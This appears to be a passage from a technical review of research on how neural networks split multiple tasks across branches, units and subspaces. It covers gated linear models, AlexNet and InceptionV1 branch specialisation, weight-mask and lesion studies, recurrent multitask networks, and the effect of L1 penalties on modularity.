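In the gated network, the gates have no time to move during a very short block, so both pathways change by the same amount and the next block reverses the change. In a longer block, the gates start to separate, and the pathway with the more open gate learns more. The researchers calculated that the gap each block adds between the pathways grows with the square of the block's length. Doubling the length therefore quadruples the gap added per block but halves the number of blocks, so the total gap added over a fixed training time doubles.

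This calculation holds only early in training, and only for blocks much shorter than the gates' response time. Blocks in the main simulation lasted about 33 times the response time, so the calculation explains the direction of the effect better than its size. The researchers tested the direction separately by varying block length while keeping total training time constant. Specialisation appeared with longer blocks, faster gates and stronger penalties on the gates.

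Nothing in the Gabor network can close a branch while a task is absent. The likely sequence begins with both branches learning part of the angle task during a long block, since neither is needed for size yet. Elastic weight consolidation then protects the important weights in both branches. When the network switches to size, it has to use the capacity left in each, so both tasks end up spread over both branches. With one-epoch blocks, neither task gets far before the other begins, and the result resembles joint training. The researchers proposed the first step, that both branches learn angle, and the rest is an interpretation of their results.

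The two designs differ in other ways that could matter:

| | Gabor network | Gated linear network |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | One for each task | The same outputs for both tasks |
| Need to know the current task | None, because it can answer both at once | Essential, because the correct answers differ |
| What protects the absent task | A penalty on changing individual weights | A closed gate, which protects a whole pathway |
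| Effect of longer blocks | More division | More specialisation |

The difference in outputs may matter as much as the gates. A network with separate outputs can perform both tasks perfectly however the tasks are divided between its branches. In the gated network, any fixed combination of the pathways gives the wrong answer for at least one task, so the network must change something whenever the task switches. Adding learned gates to the Gabor network while keeping its separate outputs would show which difference reverses the effect.

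### Spare pathways and overlapping tasks

The gated model also shows that learned gates don't always give each task a single pathway. With four pathways and two tasks, the network kept several gates open for the same task. When the researchers added a penalty on the squares of the weights, two pathways specialised and the gates of the other two fell to zero.

At first this seems to contradict the result that weight decay has no preference between splits in two-layer pathways. Here, however, the penalty applied only to the matrices, while a separate penalty limited the sum of the gates. If one pathway carries a task of strength 1 with its gate at 1, its squared weight is 1. If two pathways carry it with gates of 0.5, each needs a weight of 1 to make up the total, and the sum of squares is 2. The combination of penalties therefore favours concentration. (This is an original calculation.)

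In another simulation, the researchers built three tasks from three unrelated components, A, B and C. The tasks were A + B, A + C and B + C. Each of the three pathways learned one component, and the gates opened two pathways for each task, so every pathway served two tasks. Training separated the components rather than the tasks, as one would expect from a theory based on modes.

The researchers also tested a nonlinear network on two versions of handwritten digit recognition, the second with rearranged labels. The gates again came to reflect the current task, and the network recovered its accuracy quickly after each switch. The researchers had already trained the earlier layers on digits and added the gated pathways only near the output, so this experiment doesn't show that gates would divide up a whole deep network.

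### Many identical branches

Experiments with only two branches have few possible outcomes. *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition* (Brokman and Gilboa, 2022) used up to 32 identical branches and added their outputs, with no routing rule or penalty on the number of active branches.

The simplest networks had one unit per branch and had to learn only four examples. Training succeeded more often with more branches, and with ten or more it succeeded from nearly 100 per cent of 1,000 random starts. In a similar problem, the number of active branches stayed almost constant as the total increased, so nearly all the extra branches ended up silent. In one run with 20 branches, only three were active.

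Depth can't explain this, because each branch had just one layer, and one-layer linear pathways all learn at the same speed. The likely cause is the units' nonlinearity, leaky ReLU, which almost shuts off a unit when its weighted input is negative. With many branches, the initial total may be too high, and training would then push their outputs down until some of them shut off and almost stop learning. (This explanation is a conjecture.)

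Brokman and Gilboa then trained an image classifier with 16 branches on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Some branches contributed most to the classification and others contributed almost nothing. For horses, deer and birds, one active branch responded most strongly to close-ups of the head and another to pictures of the whole body. If each class counts as a task, these tasks were split between branches, and the same branch contributed to more than one task.

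The numbers of active and silent branches depend on a threshold. Brokman and Gilboa call a branch silent if its response is less than 10 per cent of the size of the largest branch's. Ten branches just below the threshold could together contribute nearly as much as the largest one if their outputs pointed the same way. Brokman and Gilboa also cite low covariance between branches as evidence that the branches do different things. However, their measure multiplies the raw outputs, so a silent branch automatically has a low value with every other branch.

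Their third network generated images of animals and faces by adding the outputs of nine branches to a blurred copy of the input. Different branches produced recognisable parts of the result, including fur texture, whiskers, colour patterns, and the eyes and nose for animals, and different kinds of reflected light for faces. But in the main version, a preliminary step had already split the image into components at different scales and sent a different one to each branch, so the branches had different jobs from the start. Brokman and Gilboa obtained a similar but poorer separation when every branch received the same image, which is better evidence that training itself separates the tasks.

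Brokman and Gilboa base their explanation on the gradient, which for any weight is the product of the network's overall error and the weight's effect on its own branch. They conjecture that at the end of training, this effect is zero for most combinations of weight and input, so each branch reaches a stable state independently of the others. Adding branches together does not by itself make them independent. In the two-number example with a loss of ½(a + b − 1)², changing a always changes the gradient with respect to b, even at a perfect solution. Branches become independent only if they respond to different inputs, which is what the conjecture is meant to explain.

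### Depth, width and step size

Few of these experiments vary the quantities that matter most in the theory. The Gabor experiments used one depth for each type of branch and one step size, and did not vary the size of the starting weights. Kim and Lee did vary step size, but their nonlinear test had only two small tanh pathways and followed a single mode.

*Multi-Branch Transformer* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) varies depth and width in larger networks for other reasons. The researchers trained language models of 0.8 to 2.1 billion parameters in which two to four branches run side by side between shared early and late layers. They compared wide, shallow branches with narrower, deeper ones, using about the same amount of training compute. With two shallow branches, putting about a third of the layers in the branches worked best, lowering the loss by 0.025 to 0.031 relative to an ordinary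 model. Branches of intermediate width and depth lowered it further.

A lower loss doesn't show how the branches divide the work. The design also changes how the branches compete, because the network rescales each branch's output to a standard size before combining them. A branch therefore can't stop contributing just because its signal is weak. The combining layer could still give it little or no weight, and only lesions or direct measurements of each branch's contribution would show whether this happens.

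Other recent experiments each address only part of the question. *Scaling of Wireless Foundation Models via Representation Diversity and Multi-Branch Architectures* (2026) varied the number of shared layers before three branches, but assigned each branch its own training objective in advance. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) varied depth and width in networks that learned many subtasks without separate branches. Training converged in 27 of 40 runs with two hidden layers, and in 16 of 40 with a single wider hidden layer and about the same number of weights. Without regularisation, some units mattered for several subtasks, and the amount of overlap varied greatly between runs, so five seeds may be too few to establish what is typical.

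The table lists the main predictions that still need a controlled test in nonlinear branches.

| Prediction | Closest evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Deeper identical branches concentrate a task more | The Gabor network with identical branches | The same tasks at several depths |
| Shrinking every layer's starting weights increases concentration in deep branches | None of the branch experiments above | Runs that vary only the size of the starting weights |
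| Large steps spread a task over several branches | Kim and Lee's tanh network | Several tasks, random batches and Adam |
| Tasks that need the same mode end up together | The overlapping tasks in the gated linear model | Deep branches without gates, and tasks with adjustable overlap |

The Gabor images would suit most of these tests, because researchers can generate as many as they need and the networks are small enough to train hundreds of times. Testing overlap would require new tasks, such as reporting the angle for one and a mixture of angle and size for the other. Researchers could change the mixture to vary how much the two tasks have in common while keeping the images and branches the same.

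## Measurements inside ordinary trained networks

Few networks have branches designed for an experiment. Engineers usually train networks to perform well, and researchers have to look afterwards for how the work is divided. Some of these networks have branches that engineers added for speed or accuracy, and others have none. Researchers must therefore first decide which parts to compare, and that choice can reverse the answer they get.

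### Colour and texture in AlexNet

AlexNet's two branches exchange no information until they rejoin after the second layer. They already split texture and colour between them in the first layer, where one branch consists largely of black-and-white Gabor filters, which respond to edges and stripes at particular angles, and the other responds to broad patches of colour. *Branch Specialization* (Voss et al., 2021) found the same split in the second layer. The split also reappears when researchers retrain AlexNet, divide the first few layers of other architectures in two, or train on photographs of places instead of the usual ImageNet pictures.

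The linear theory alone can't easily explain this regularity. Features that settled independently would rarely split so cleanly, so something must keep related features together.

However, AlexNet has only one task, naming the main object in a picture, and colour and texture are features it uses to do that. Recognising a strawberry may well require both. Each kind of feature is concentrated in one branch, but the network probably uses both branches to recognise each class.

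AlexNet also splits its later layers, but Voss and colleagues saw only dozens of small clusters there and weren't confident that these were more than noise.

### Feature counts in InceptionV1

The pattern is clearer in InceptionV1, an image classifier with nine blocks of four branches each. The branches differ in width and filter size. Voss and colleagues looked mainly at the narrowest branch, which has 5-by-5 filters, and counted certain types of feature in two neighbouring layers.

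| Layer | Units in the 5-by-5 branch | Type of feature | Found in that branch | Odds under random placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mixed3a | 32 of 256 | Black-and-white versus colour | 9 of 9 | Below 1 in 10⁸ |
| mixed3b | 96 of 480 | Curves, circles, spirals and similar shapes | 30 of 30 | Below 1 in 10²⁰ |

The odds assume that a feature is equally likely to occupy any unit in the layer. In mixed3a the branch has one eighth of the units, so all nine features would land in it with a probability of (1/8)⁹, or about one in 134 million. If Voss and colleagues chose what to count after looking at the units, the true odds are less extreme, because many other coincidences could have caught their attention. But even with 100 possible types of feature and four possible branches, a match this good would turn up by chance only about once in 335,000 networks. (These are original calculations.)

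Chance is therefore not a plausible explanation, but filter size might be, since larger filters may suit certain features. Voss and colleagues raise this objection and answer it by comparing the two layers, which contain fairly similar features. If filter size alone determined where features form, the 5-by-5 branch should contain both colour and curves in both layers, but it has no curves in mixed3a and no colour in mixed3b.

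That answers the simplest version of the objection well. Filter size could still matter if each layer needs its larger filters for something different, and only branches with filters of the same size would show whether it does. The counts also come from a single trained network. Voss and colleagues say that branches for curves seem common in other models, but describe this evidence as anecdotal.

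### Why related features might stay together

Voss and colleagues propose a feedback loop between the layers of a branch. Suppose one branch happens to start with slightly more colour detectors in its first layer. Its second layer receives input only from that branch, so it can build colour-based features more easily than the other branch can. Once it does, the error signal it passes back favours still more colour detectors in the first layer.

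They present this hypothesis as an intuition and don't test it. It would fill a gap in the linear theory, where modes in the same pathway don't help one another. It also correctly implies that restricting the second layer's input is essential. If the second layer received input from both halves of the first, moving a unit from one half to the other would change nothing, so any grouping would be arbitrary.

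They also suggest that related features work better in the same branch because they need to exchange more information. In that case, good solutions would have this grouping however training reached them, whereas the feedback loop attributes the grouping to the course of training. An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by giving one branch a few extra colour detectors at the start. If the feedback loop is responsible, that branch should usually become the colour branch.

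Voss and colleagues tested whether the grouping exists without branches. They took the absolute values of the weights between the first two layers of InceptionV1, which are not split into branches, and used singular value decomposition to find the main patterns in which units connect to which. The largest pattern separated colour from black and white, and the second appeared to reflect how fine the detail was. They therefore predicted that a network with four branches would sort its features by fineness as well as colour. They built a small network to test this, and it had one branch for fine black-and-white detail, one for medium detail that was mostly black and white, one for medium-scale colour and one for broad colour. The result is some evidence for their view that branches reveal a grouping that would exist anyway, although they show only one such network.

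Branches can also exist in networks whose diagrams show none. In a residual network, each block adds its result to its own input. If two linear blocks multiply their inputs by a and b, the output is

(1 + b)(1 + a)x = x + ax + bx + abx.

The terms ax and bx are the contributions of two parallel pathways, and abx is the part that passes through both blocks in turn. In an example made up for this report, a = b = 0.1, so the parallel part is 0.2x and the serial part is 0.01x. Voss and colleagues typically see blocks specialise in very deep residual networks such as ResNet-152, perhaps because the exact position of a block matters less there. They give no counts for these networks, so the evidence is much weaker than for InceptionV1. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, also add up the outputs of their blocks, so the idea is worth testing in them.

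### Faces and objects

Recognising faces and recognising objects are closer to separate tasks, because researchers can train a network on both and score each one. In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Martinez and colleagues trained one network to do both. Silencing the units that mattered most for faces reduced face recognition far more than object recognition, and silencing the units that mattered most for objects had the opposite effect. Since the face units were chosen for their importance to face recognition, silencing them was certain to impair it, so the informative result is the much smaller drop in object recognition.

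According to MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition*, the early steps relied on general visual processing and the final stages on components dedicated to faces. Because the two tasks shared early layers but had dedicated units later on, it would be misleading to describe the whole network as either shared or separated.

Nancy Kanwisher, one of the researchers, said that nothing in the design favoured faces, and took the result as a sign that a separate face system "is what an optimized solution looks like". The experiment shows only that training reached a separated solution, not that a shared one would perform worse. Researchers could test whether it would by forcing the late stages to serve both tasks and comparing the errors.

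The lesions matter because units can respond selectively to faces before any training. *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks* (Song, Baek and colleagues, 2020) compared responses to faces and 15 other kinds of image in an AlexNet with randomly shuffled weights, and found face-selective units in the last convolutional layer. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* cites earlier evidence that random networks can support image classification. A face-selective unit in a trained network may therefore be left over from the random initial weights. Such units could also give faces a head start in one part of the network, but this is conjecture.

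### Finding a function by deleting weights

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) started with a task and looked for a small set of weights that could still perform it, rather than silencing part of the network and checking which task it then performed worse.

They first trained a network normally and froze its weights. They then gave each weight an adjustable probability of being kept, starting at 0.9. At every step, they drew random masks that kept some weights and deleted the others, measured the error on the chosen task, and used gradient descent to adjust the probabilities. A penalty lowered the probabilities of weights that were not needed for the task. Finally, they kept the weights with a probability above one half. The penalty applied only to the mask, so it did not affect the original training.

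The mask can't rescale weights, which limits its ability to create a function the network didn't already have. But deleting weights can still change what the network computes, so the method isn't completely neutral.

In one experiment, a network received a pair of two-digit numbers and a signal for addition or multiplication, and had to produce the last two digits of the answer. Both operations used the same inputs and outputs. The masks for the two operations overlapped more in the first and last layers than in the hidden layers between them, so the network had partly separated the two computations.

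Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, which makes the overlap hard to summarise in one number. Suppose addition used 100 weights and multiplication used the same 100 plus 280 more. Dividing the number of shared weights by the number in at least one mask would give only 0.26, which looks like substantial separation even though addition has no weights of its own. Dividing by the size of the smaller mask would give 1, because multiplication uses every weight that addition uses. (This example is not from the paper.) Csordás and colleagues use both measures but prefer to draw conclusions from how performance changes.

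With only its addition weights, a feedforward network, where data passes through each layer once, usually added the two numbers even when the signal specified multiplication. An LSTM, a type of network that processes its input over several time steps, tended to give invalid answers. The researchers took this as a sign that the two operations depended more on each other in the LSTM than in the feedforward network.

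### The same addition learned twice

Csordás and colleagues then had networks perform the same operation twice. Given four numbers, a, b, c and d, the network had to produce a + b on one set of outputs and c + d on another. The feedforward network received one pair at a time, since it can't pass both pairs through a single adder at once. Both types of network learned two adders, although one would have been enough.

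The table shows accuracy, averaged over ten runs, after the researchers found the weights for a + b. Guessing would be right 1 per cent of the time.

| Weights left in the network | Feedforward: a + b | Feedforward: c + d | LSTM: a + b | LSTM: c + d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those for a + b | 100% | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| All except those for a + b | 20% | 94% | 2% | 100% |

The researchers conclude that weight sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the tasks are. Two different operations with common inputs and outputs shared more weights than two identical operations with separate inputs and outputs. Using separate weights for identical operations is wasteful, because each adder learns only from its own pair of numbers, while a shared adder would learn from both pairs.

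The result is compatible with the neural race, in which a shared hidden layer developed even though every domain had its own inputs and outputs. In that experiment, training linked the domains by pairing each input domain with several output domains. In the double-addition task, each pair of numbers has its own output and no link to the other pair. The correlations between inputs and outputs therefore form two separate blocks, so even in the linear theory the two additions would have separate modes. (This is an original deduction.) Similar tasks share a pathway only if something in the training data favors a common code.

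Limited capacity can also force tasks to share weights. Csordás and colleagues trained a network on a series of digit-recognition tasks, each with the pixels in a different order. The last layer had the lowest capacity and filled up first, so later tasks had to reuse its weights.

The researchers also found dedicated weights in larger problems. In image classifiers, deleting weights that served mainly one class sharply reduced accuracy on that class. In LSTMs and transformers that translated written commands into actions, some weights dealt only with particular combinations of commands, although the same rules governed all the combinations. This specialisation was a weakness, because the networks had partly learned special cases instead of the general rules.

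### Many cognitive tasks in one recurrent network

Recurrent networks feed their hidden activity back into themselves at each time step, so their units form one interconnected pool with no obvious pathways to compare. In 2019, Yang and colleagues trained such networks on a set of cognitive tasks, with an extra group of inputs that identified the current task. In the Anti task, the network had to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in DM1 it had to report the stronger of two stimuli.

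To find out which units serve which task, Yang and colleagues compared how much each unit's activity varies during the two tasks. If the variances are V_A and V_B, the score is

(V_A − V_B) / (V_A + V_B).

The score is 1 for a unit that varies only in task A, −1 for one that varies only in task B, and 0 for one that varies equally in both. Saha and colleagues repeated this analysis in 2026 on networks trained on 11 of the tasks. They counted a unit as specialised if its score was above 0.5 or below −0.5, meaning it varied more than three times as much in one task as in the other.

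The share of specialised units depended on the nonlinearity. With softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, 74 per cent of units were specialised for Anti or DM1. With tanh, only 30 per cent were, and most units varied by similar amounts in both tasks. Yang and colleagues had seen the same contrast and concluded that tanh networks lacked a modular structure. The choice of nonlinearity is easy to overlook when a study bases its network on an earlier one. For example, *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* keeps the original softplus architecture for simplicity, and so uses the version in which specialised units are easiest to find.

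### From units to subspaces

A subspace is a set of directions in the space of all possible activity patterns, and each direction is a particular combination of units. Suppose a is a quantity needed for task A, b is a quantity needed for task B, and two units have the activities

h₁ = a + b and h₂ = a − b.

Both units serve both tasks, and silencing either one damages both. But the sum of the two activities depends only on a, and their difference depends only on b. Removing the sum from the network's activity would destroy task A and leave task B intact. The units are shared, while the directions are dedicated. (This is an original illustration.)

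The linear theory already describes networks in terms of directions, because a mode is a pattern over many units. In a deep linear network, rotating a hidden layer's activity and reversing the rotation in the next layer leaves the output unchanged. Individual units therefore have no special status, and counting specialised ones would reveal little about how the network divides its tasks.

Saha and colleagues searched for separate subspaces and then silenced them while the network performed each task. They scored the separation as the smaller of the two intended losses in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended ones, counting negative results as zero. The table illustrates the score with averages over ten simpler networks, which they trained to report either the motion or the colour of a stimulus. Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy.

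| Silenced subspace | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 87% |
| Motion | 51% | 84% |
| Colour | 85% | 56% |
| All remaining directions | 72% | 72% |

The intended losses are 36 and 31 percentage points and the unintended ones are 3 and 2, so the score is 31 − 3 = 28 points, or 0.28. The last row shows that the separation is incomplete. Both tasks also depend on activity outside their own subspaces, and losing it harms them equally.

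For Anti and DM1 in the networks with 11 tasks, the scores were as follows.

| What the researchers silenced | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Individual units, chosen by variance | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Subspaces at right angles to each other | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Subspaces at any angle | 0.70 | 0.47 |

A better search for groups of units raised the tanh score only to 0.08. The tanh network therefore looks completely mixed at the level of units but fairly well separated at the level of subspaces. Trying to remove a task by deleting units will fail, but editing patterns of activity may largely succeed.

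The scores for subspaces at any angle are the best from several settings, so they are somewhat inflated. But a flexible search doesn't find separation everywhere. In the motion and colour networks, Saha and colleagues tried 100 random transformations per network, each stretching by the same amount as the learned one, and got an average score of about 0.001. Repeating the search with shuffled answers gave 0.01.

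Related tasks did not separate. Saha and colleagues paired DM1 with a version that includes a delay and with another that requires the network to ignore a second source of information. Even the best settings gave scores of at most 0.05 with softplus and 0.002 with tanh, as expected if tasks that need the same modes end up together. For the delayed version, though, a low score was almost inevitable because the task requires everything that DM1 does plus memory. Any damage to DM1 should therefore harm it too, even if the memory component has its own subspace.

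Other studies of recurrent networks also find that related tasks overlap in the network and unrelated ones separate. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, suggested that a network's functional structure need not line up with its units. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* (2025) describes networks trained on 15 cognitive tasks that reuse the same patterns of activity over time for several tasks. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* (2026) analysed 20 networks, each trained on five choice tasks. While the network was receiving the task cue, four of the tasks used largely overlapping subspaces. The fifth task, which presented its options one after another and required memory, used a subspace almost at right angles to the rest. These angles describe how activity is arranged, and confirming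 that the tasks depend on this arrangement would require lesions.

### Vision and language models

Saha and colleagues also applied their method to larger networks, including several transformers. They tried to separate a picture's content from its artistic style in image models, and grammar from meaning in language models. Again, regrouping individual units achieved little, and more flexible transformations achieved much more. In the image transformer Swin-Base, the flexible transformations produced a style subspace that was 16 times as good as the content subspace at finding pictures in the same style. With regrouping alone, the ratio was 1.1. Language models with between 160 million and 1.5 billion parameters showed a similar pattern. The main exception was the ResNet family of image models, in which style remained hard to separate.

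Their abstract describes these results as separation under ablation (lesioning). For the vision and language models, however, they only measured which pictures or sentences were close together in each subspace. They acknowledge in their discussion that the next step is to remove a subspace and see what the model can no longer do. Until someone does, the results show that the information is separable, but not that the model's computations are.

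In their own experiment with motion and colour, they found a single direction for each property that explained about 77 per cent of the variation in motion and 76 per cent in colour. But removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. They had to remove subspaces with about 15 dimensions to clearly reduce accuracy.

Content, style, grammar and meaning are also properties the researchers chose, rather than tasks they trained the models on separately. The results partly replicate, in transformers, the contrast between units and subspaces. They don't show whether training a transformer on several tasks produces a separate part of the network for each one.

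### Backups and causes

The motion experiment also illustrates the problem of backups. A researcher who tested only the direction that best predicted motion would have wrongly concluded that the network did not use motion.

Weight masks can similarly miss some of the weights that can perform a task. A mask shows that one set of weights is sufficient, but another set might be too, and the penalty encourages the search to discard duplicates. In the double-addition experiment, the feedforward network still gave the correct answer for a + b 20 per cent of the time after losing the weights for that sum. This is 20 times the rate of guessing, so some of the ability must have been in other weights.

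As in the Gabor experiments, one precaution is to test each part alone as well as removing it. *Multitask computation through dynamics in recurrent spiking neural networks* (2023) did this with clusters of units in spiking networks, where units communicate by brief pulses. The same cluster could play quite different roles in a task depending on which type of input carried the stimulus, so testing one version of a task may not reveal everything a cluster does. Béna and Goodman add that single lesions can lead to wrong conclusions about cause, even when two lesions each damage a different task.

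Better lesion experiments still would not explain why a network divided its tasks in a particular way. The comparison between softplus and tanh changes only the nonlinearity, and shows that it affects whether single units specialise. The other studies mostly examine trained networks without varying the starting weights, depth or step size. Ordinary training can also include penalties. AlexNet, for example, was trained with weight decay, which can itself favour concentration in deep pathways. A dedicated group of units could result from a random head start or from a penalty, and lesions would give the same results in both cases.

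## Experiments that put a cost on connections or active modules

To find out how much of a network's specialisation comes from a penalty, researchers can train the same network on the same tasks with and without it. Bowen Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, did this with 30 runs per setting. (This is not the Shi who worked on linear pathways with Shea-Brown and Buice.)

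### Five rules in one network

The network received two whole numbers between 0 and 127, a and b, in binary. It had to produce the last seven binary digits of a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b), each on its own group of outputs. It had three hidden layers of 300 ReLU units and no branches. The researchers compared training that minimized only the error with training that also minimized an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values.

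To find which weights served which rule, they estimated how much each rule's output would change if a given weight were zero. They squared this change and divided it by the typical squared size of the rule's output, which gave every weight five importance scores, one per rule. For each rule, they kept the top quarter of scores in each layer and set the rest to zero.

Suppose a fraction p₁ of a weight's total importance belongs to rule 1, p₂ to rule 2, and so on. The weight's concentration is then

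(p₁² + p₂² + … + p₅² − 1/5) / (1 − 1/5).

A weight scores 1 if it serves only one rule, 0.375 if it serves two equally, and 0 if it serves all five equally. The layer's score, M, is the average of its weights' scores, with important weights counting for more.

Without a penalty, the median M was 0.278 in the first layer, 0.375 in the second and 0.277 in the third. The second layer's median was the same as if every weight served two rules equally. An L1 penalty of strength 1 raised the second and third layers to 0.440 and 0.481. At strength 5, the third layer reached 0.883, the score of a weight with about 95 per cent of its importance in one rule and the rest in another. Doubling the strength to 10 made little difference (0.874). The first layer stayed comparatively unspecialised at every strength.

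The low score in the first layer is not due to a weaker penalty. Bowen Shi and colleagues averaged the penalty within each weight matrix, and the first matrix is much smaller than the next two, so each of its weights cost about 21 times as much. They suggest that the early layers compute features that all the rules can use, and that later layers make the rules easier to separate. Part of the pattern may also follow from the wiring. A weight into the third layer affects the output through only one unit, so if the penalty leaves that unit connected to one rule's outputs, every weight into it automatically serves one rule. A weight into the first layer can reach the outputs by thousands of routes. (Both points are original deductions from the design.)

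### Why absolute values matter

An L2 penalty, the squared penalty used in weight decay, had a much weaker effect than L1. At the same nominal strength, it left M lower in the deeper layers, and a larger set of weights was selected for each rule but performed that rule less accurately. A penalty on the square roots of the weights gave results similar to L1.

A small linear example helps to explain the difference. Two tasks depend on separate inputs, x₁ and x₂, and the network has two hidden units. It can give each task its own unit, or it can store the sum of the inputs in one unit and their difference in the other, suitably scaled, and undo the mixing at the output. Both versions compute the same thing. (The costs are original calculations.)

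| Arrangement | Sum of squared weights | Sum of absolute weights |
|---|---|---|
| One unit per task | 4 | 4 |
| Both units carry a mixture | 4 | 5.66 |

Weight decay favours neither arrangement here, but L1 favours dedicated units because spreading a signal over several weights increases the sum of their absolute values. If the two tasks need the same feature, however, L1 favours sharing, since the penalty is 2.83 for one unit that serves both tasks and 4 for two dedicated units. The L1 penalty is also 4 if two identical units each carry half of both tasks, so unlike weight decay, L1 favours concentrating the signal in one unit even in two-layer pathways.

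Both arrangements divide the tasks in the same way, but the second separates them only along combinations of units, like the subspaces that Saha and colleagues found in tanh networks. M would differ greatly between the two, so an L1 penalty could raise M partly by aligning an existing separation with individual weights. ReLU networks can't mix their units as freely as linear ones, so we can't assume that this explains the whole effect. Searching for subspaces in the networks trained without a penalty would show how much it explains.

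Another of their experiments suggests that the unpenalised networks did contain usable separate computations. The researchers took the weights selected for addition as one subnetwork and those selected for multiplication as another. They computed a(a + b) without retraining by feeding the first subnetwork's output, together with a, into the second. The combination was substantially accurate at every penalty strength, including zero, although the unpenalised subnetworks were much larger.

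### Does the top-quarter rule colour the result?

The selection procedure most directly affects the count of weights. Without a penalty, almost every weight has some influence on every rule, so the procedure selects about a quarter of them whatever the network has learned. With a strong penalty, most weights have no measurable influence, and a minimum score excludes them. In the smallest case, the weights for a(a + b) made up 1.1 per cent of the total. The small selections are therefore meaningful, but the figure of one quarter does not show how many weights a rule needed.

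The effect on M is harder to judge because there are two opposing biases. M counts a weight that just misses the top quarter for a second rule as having no effect on that rule. This mostly inflates the scores of unpenalised networks, whose weights have many such small effects, so the true difference between the networks could be larger than reported.

Smaller selections, however, overlap less by chance. If each rule's weights were selected at random and all selected weights were equally important, M would be 0.51 if every rule kept a quarter of the weights, and 0.88 if every rule kept 5 per cent (original calculations). By this comparison, the unpenalised networks reused the same weights for different rules far more than chance would produce. But a score of 0.883 could result simply from each rule keeping few weights, even if nothing pushes the rules to use different ones. A better baseline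 would shuffle each rule's importance scores among the weights that survived the penalty, and compare the real M with the shuffled one.

The accuracy tests need a similar correction. Accuracy is the share of binary digits that are correct, so random guessing scores 50 per cent. The lowest accuracy of any full network on a(a + b) was 78 per cent. A subnetwork with random output would still have kept 64 per cent of that accuracy.

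### Changing the importance of a rule

In the Gabor experiments, weighting one task more heavily hardly changed which branch did what, as the linear theory predicts. Adding a penalty on weights changes that prediction. For a weight that serves only one rule, multiplying that rule's error by five has the same effect as cutting the weight's penalty to a fifth, so that rule should be able to keep more weights.

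Bowen Shi and colleagues emphasised each rule in turn, and the results only partly matched expectations. Emphasising a² or b² slightly enlarged that rule's selection and improved its accuracy, but accuracy on the other rules fell on average. Emphasising ab or a(a + b) enlarged the selections for most rules and improved accuracy on all five. Emphasising addition shrank the selections and reduced accuracy even on addition. These networks used a step size 500 times as large as in the main comparison and a penalty five times as strong, so unstable training may account for some of the differences.

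### Rationing connections between two modules

A researcher can also limit connections without adding a term to the loss. Béna and Goodman did this with two recurrent modules that each received an image of one digit. The network had to name one digit if both were odd or both even, and the other digit otherwise. Each module only needs to recognise its own digit and send the other module a single bit indicating whether that digit is odd or even.

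The fraction p of possible connections between the modules determines how separate they are structurally. For two equal modules that are fully connected internally, the standard measure of structural modularity is

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)),

which runs from 0 when everything is connected to 0.5 when nothing connects the modules. The researchers measured functional specialisation separately, by comparing how strongly a module was linked to its own digit and to the other one.

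With 100 neurons per module, two of the three measures of specialisation began to rise only when Q exceeded 0.49. The third, based on weight masks, stayed low until about 0.4. In later experiments with 25 neurons per module, Béna and Goodman found only weak specialisation even above 0.4. The table converts Q into numbers of connections, which makes this less surprising. (The conversions are original calculations.)

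| Q | Share of possible connections | Connections each way, 25 neurons | Connections each way, 100 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 17.6% | 110 | 1,765 |
| 0.40 | 11.1% | 69 | 1,111 |
| 0.49 | 1.0% | 6 | 101 |

Identifying one of ten digits takes 3.3 bits, which a hundred connections can easily carry. Two modules that look almost completely separate on a wiring diagram can therefore still send each other which digit each has identified. The loss doesn't penalize sending more than the one necessary bit, so gradient descent isn't pushed to limit what the modules share.

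The structure of the data also affected how much the modules specialised. They specialised less when the two digits tended to be the same, because knowing one digit then revealed much about the other, and more when each module received letters from its own separate set.

Specialisation depended mainly on the number of connections when each module received only its own digit. When both modules received both digits, it depended mainly on module size, and appeared when a module became too small to recognise two digits by itself. Specialisation was weaker overall with shared inputs, but this design is closer to the theory, in which all the parallel pathways receive the same input. The results suggest that identical modules are unlikely to divide such a task if each has more than enough capacity to do it alone.

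The specialisation scores also depended on how the modules produced the answer. When the more confident module decided alone, one module often made all the decisions while the other supplied information. The deciding module then needed information about both digits, so it counted as unspecialised even though the modules were still dividing the work. Scores were higher when the modules shared an output layer.

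Specialisation changed while the network processed a single pair of digits. With many connections between modules, specialisation dropped as soon as the modules first communicated. A module temporarily specialised in the other module's digit if that digit appeared before its own. A lesion study that measures each module only once, at the end, would miss these changes.

*Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* penalises the information that two groups of units share, rather than their connections. One of its tasks was to hold two independent items in memory. Without the penalty, the networks developed units that responded to both items, even though the task seems ideal for separate groups. With the penalty, the groups specialised.

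### Small networks with many tasks

A shortage of units across a whole network might encourage specialisation even if the network starts without modules, as a shortage inside each module may. Wu and Gu (2024), in *Emergence of Modular Structure in the Recurrent Neural Network*, trained recurrent networks on up to 20 cognitive tasks and varied the number of units. With 64 or 32 units, the number of tasks made no clear difference to how modular the weights were, as measured by Q. With 25 or 16 units, networks that learned more tasks had higher Q, and those that learned only three had a much lower Q than the rest. These results are averages over five runs.

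*Task-structured Modularity Emerges in Artificial Networks and Aligns with Brain Architecture* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports more modularity after training on several tasks than after training on one, especially when the tasks exceed the network's capacity. Modularity was highest when the tasks arrived one after another. These networks also kept performing well when the researchers removed selected connections.

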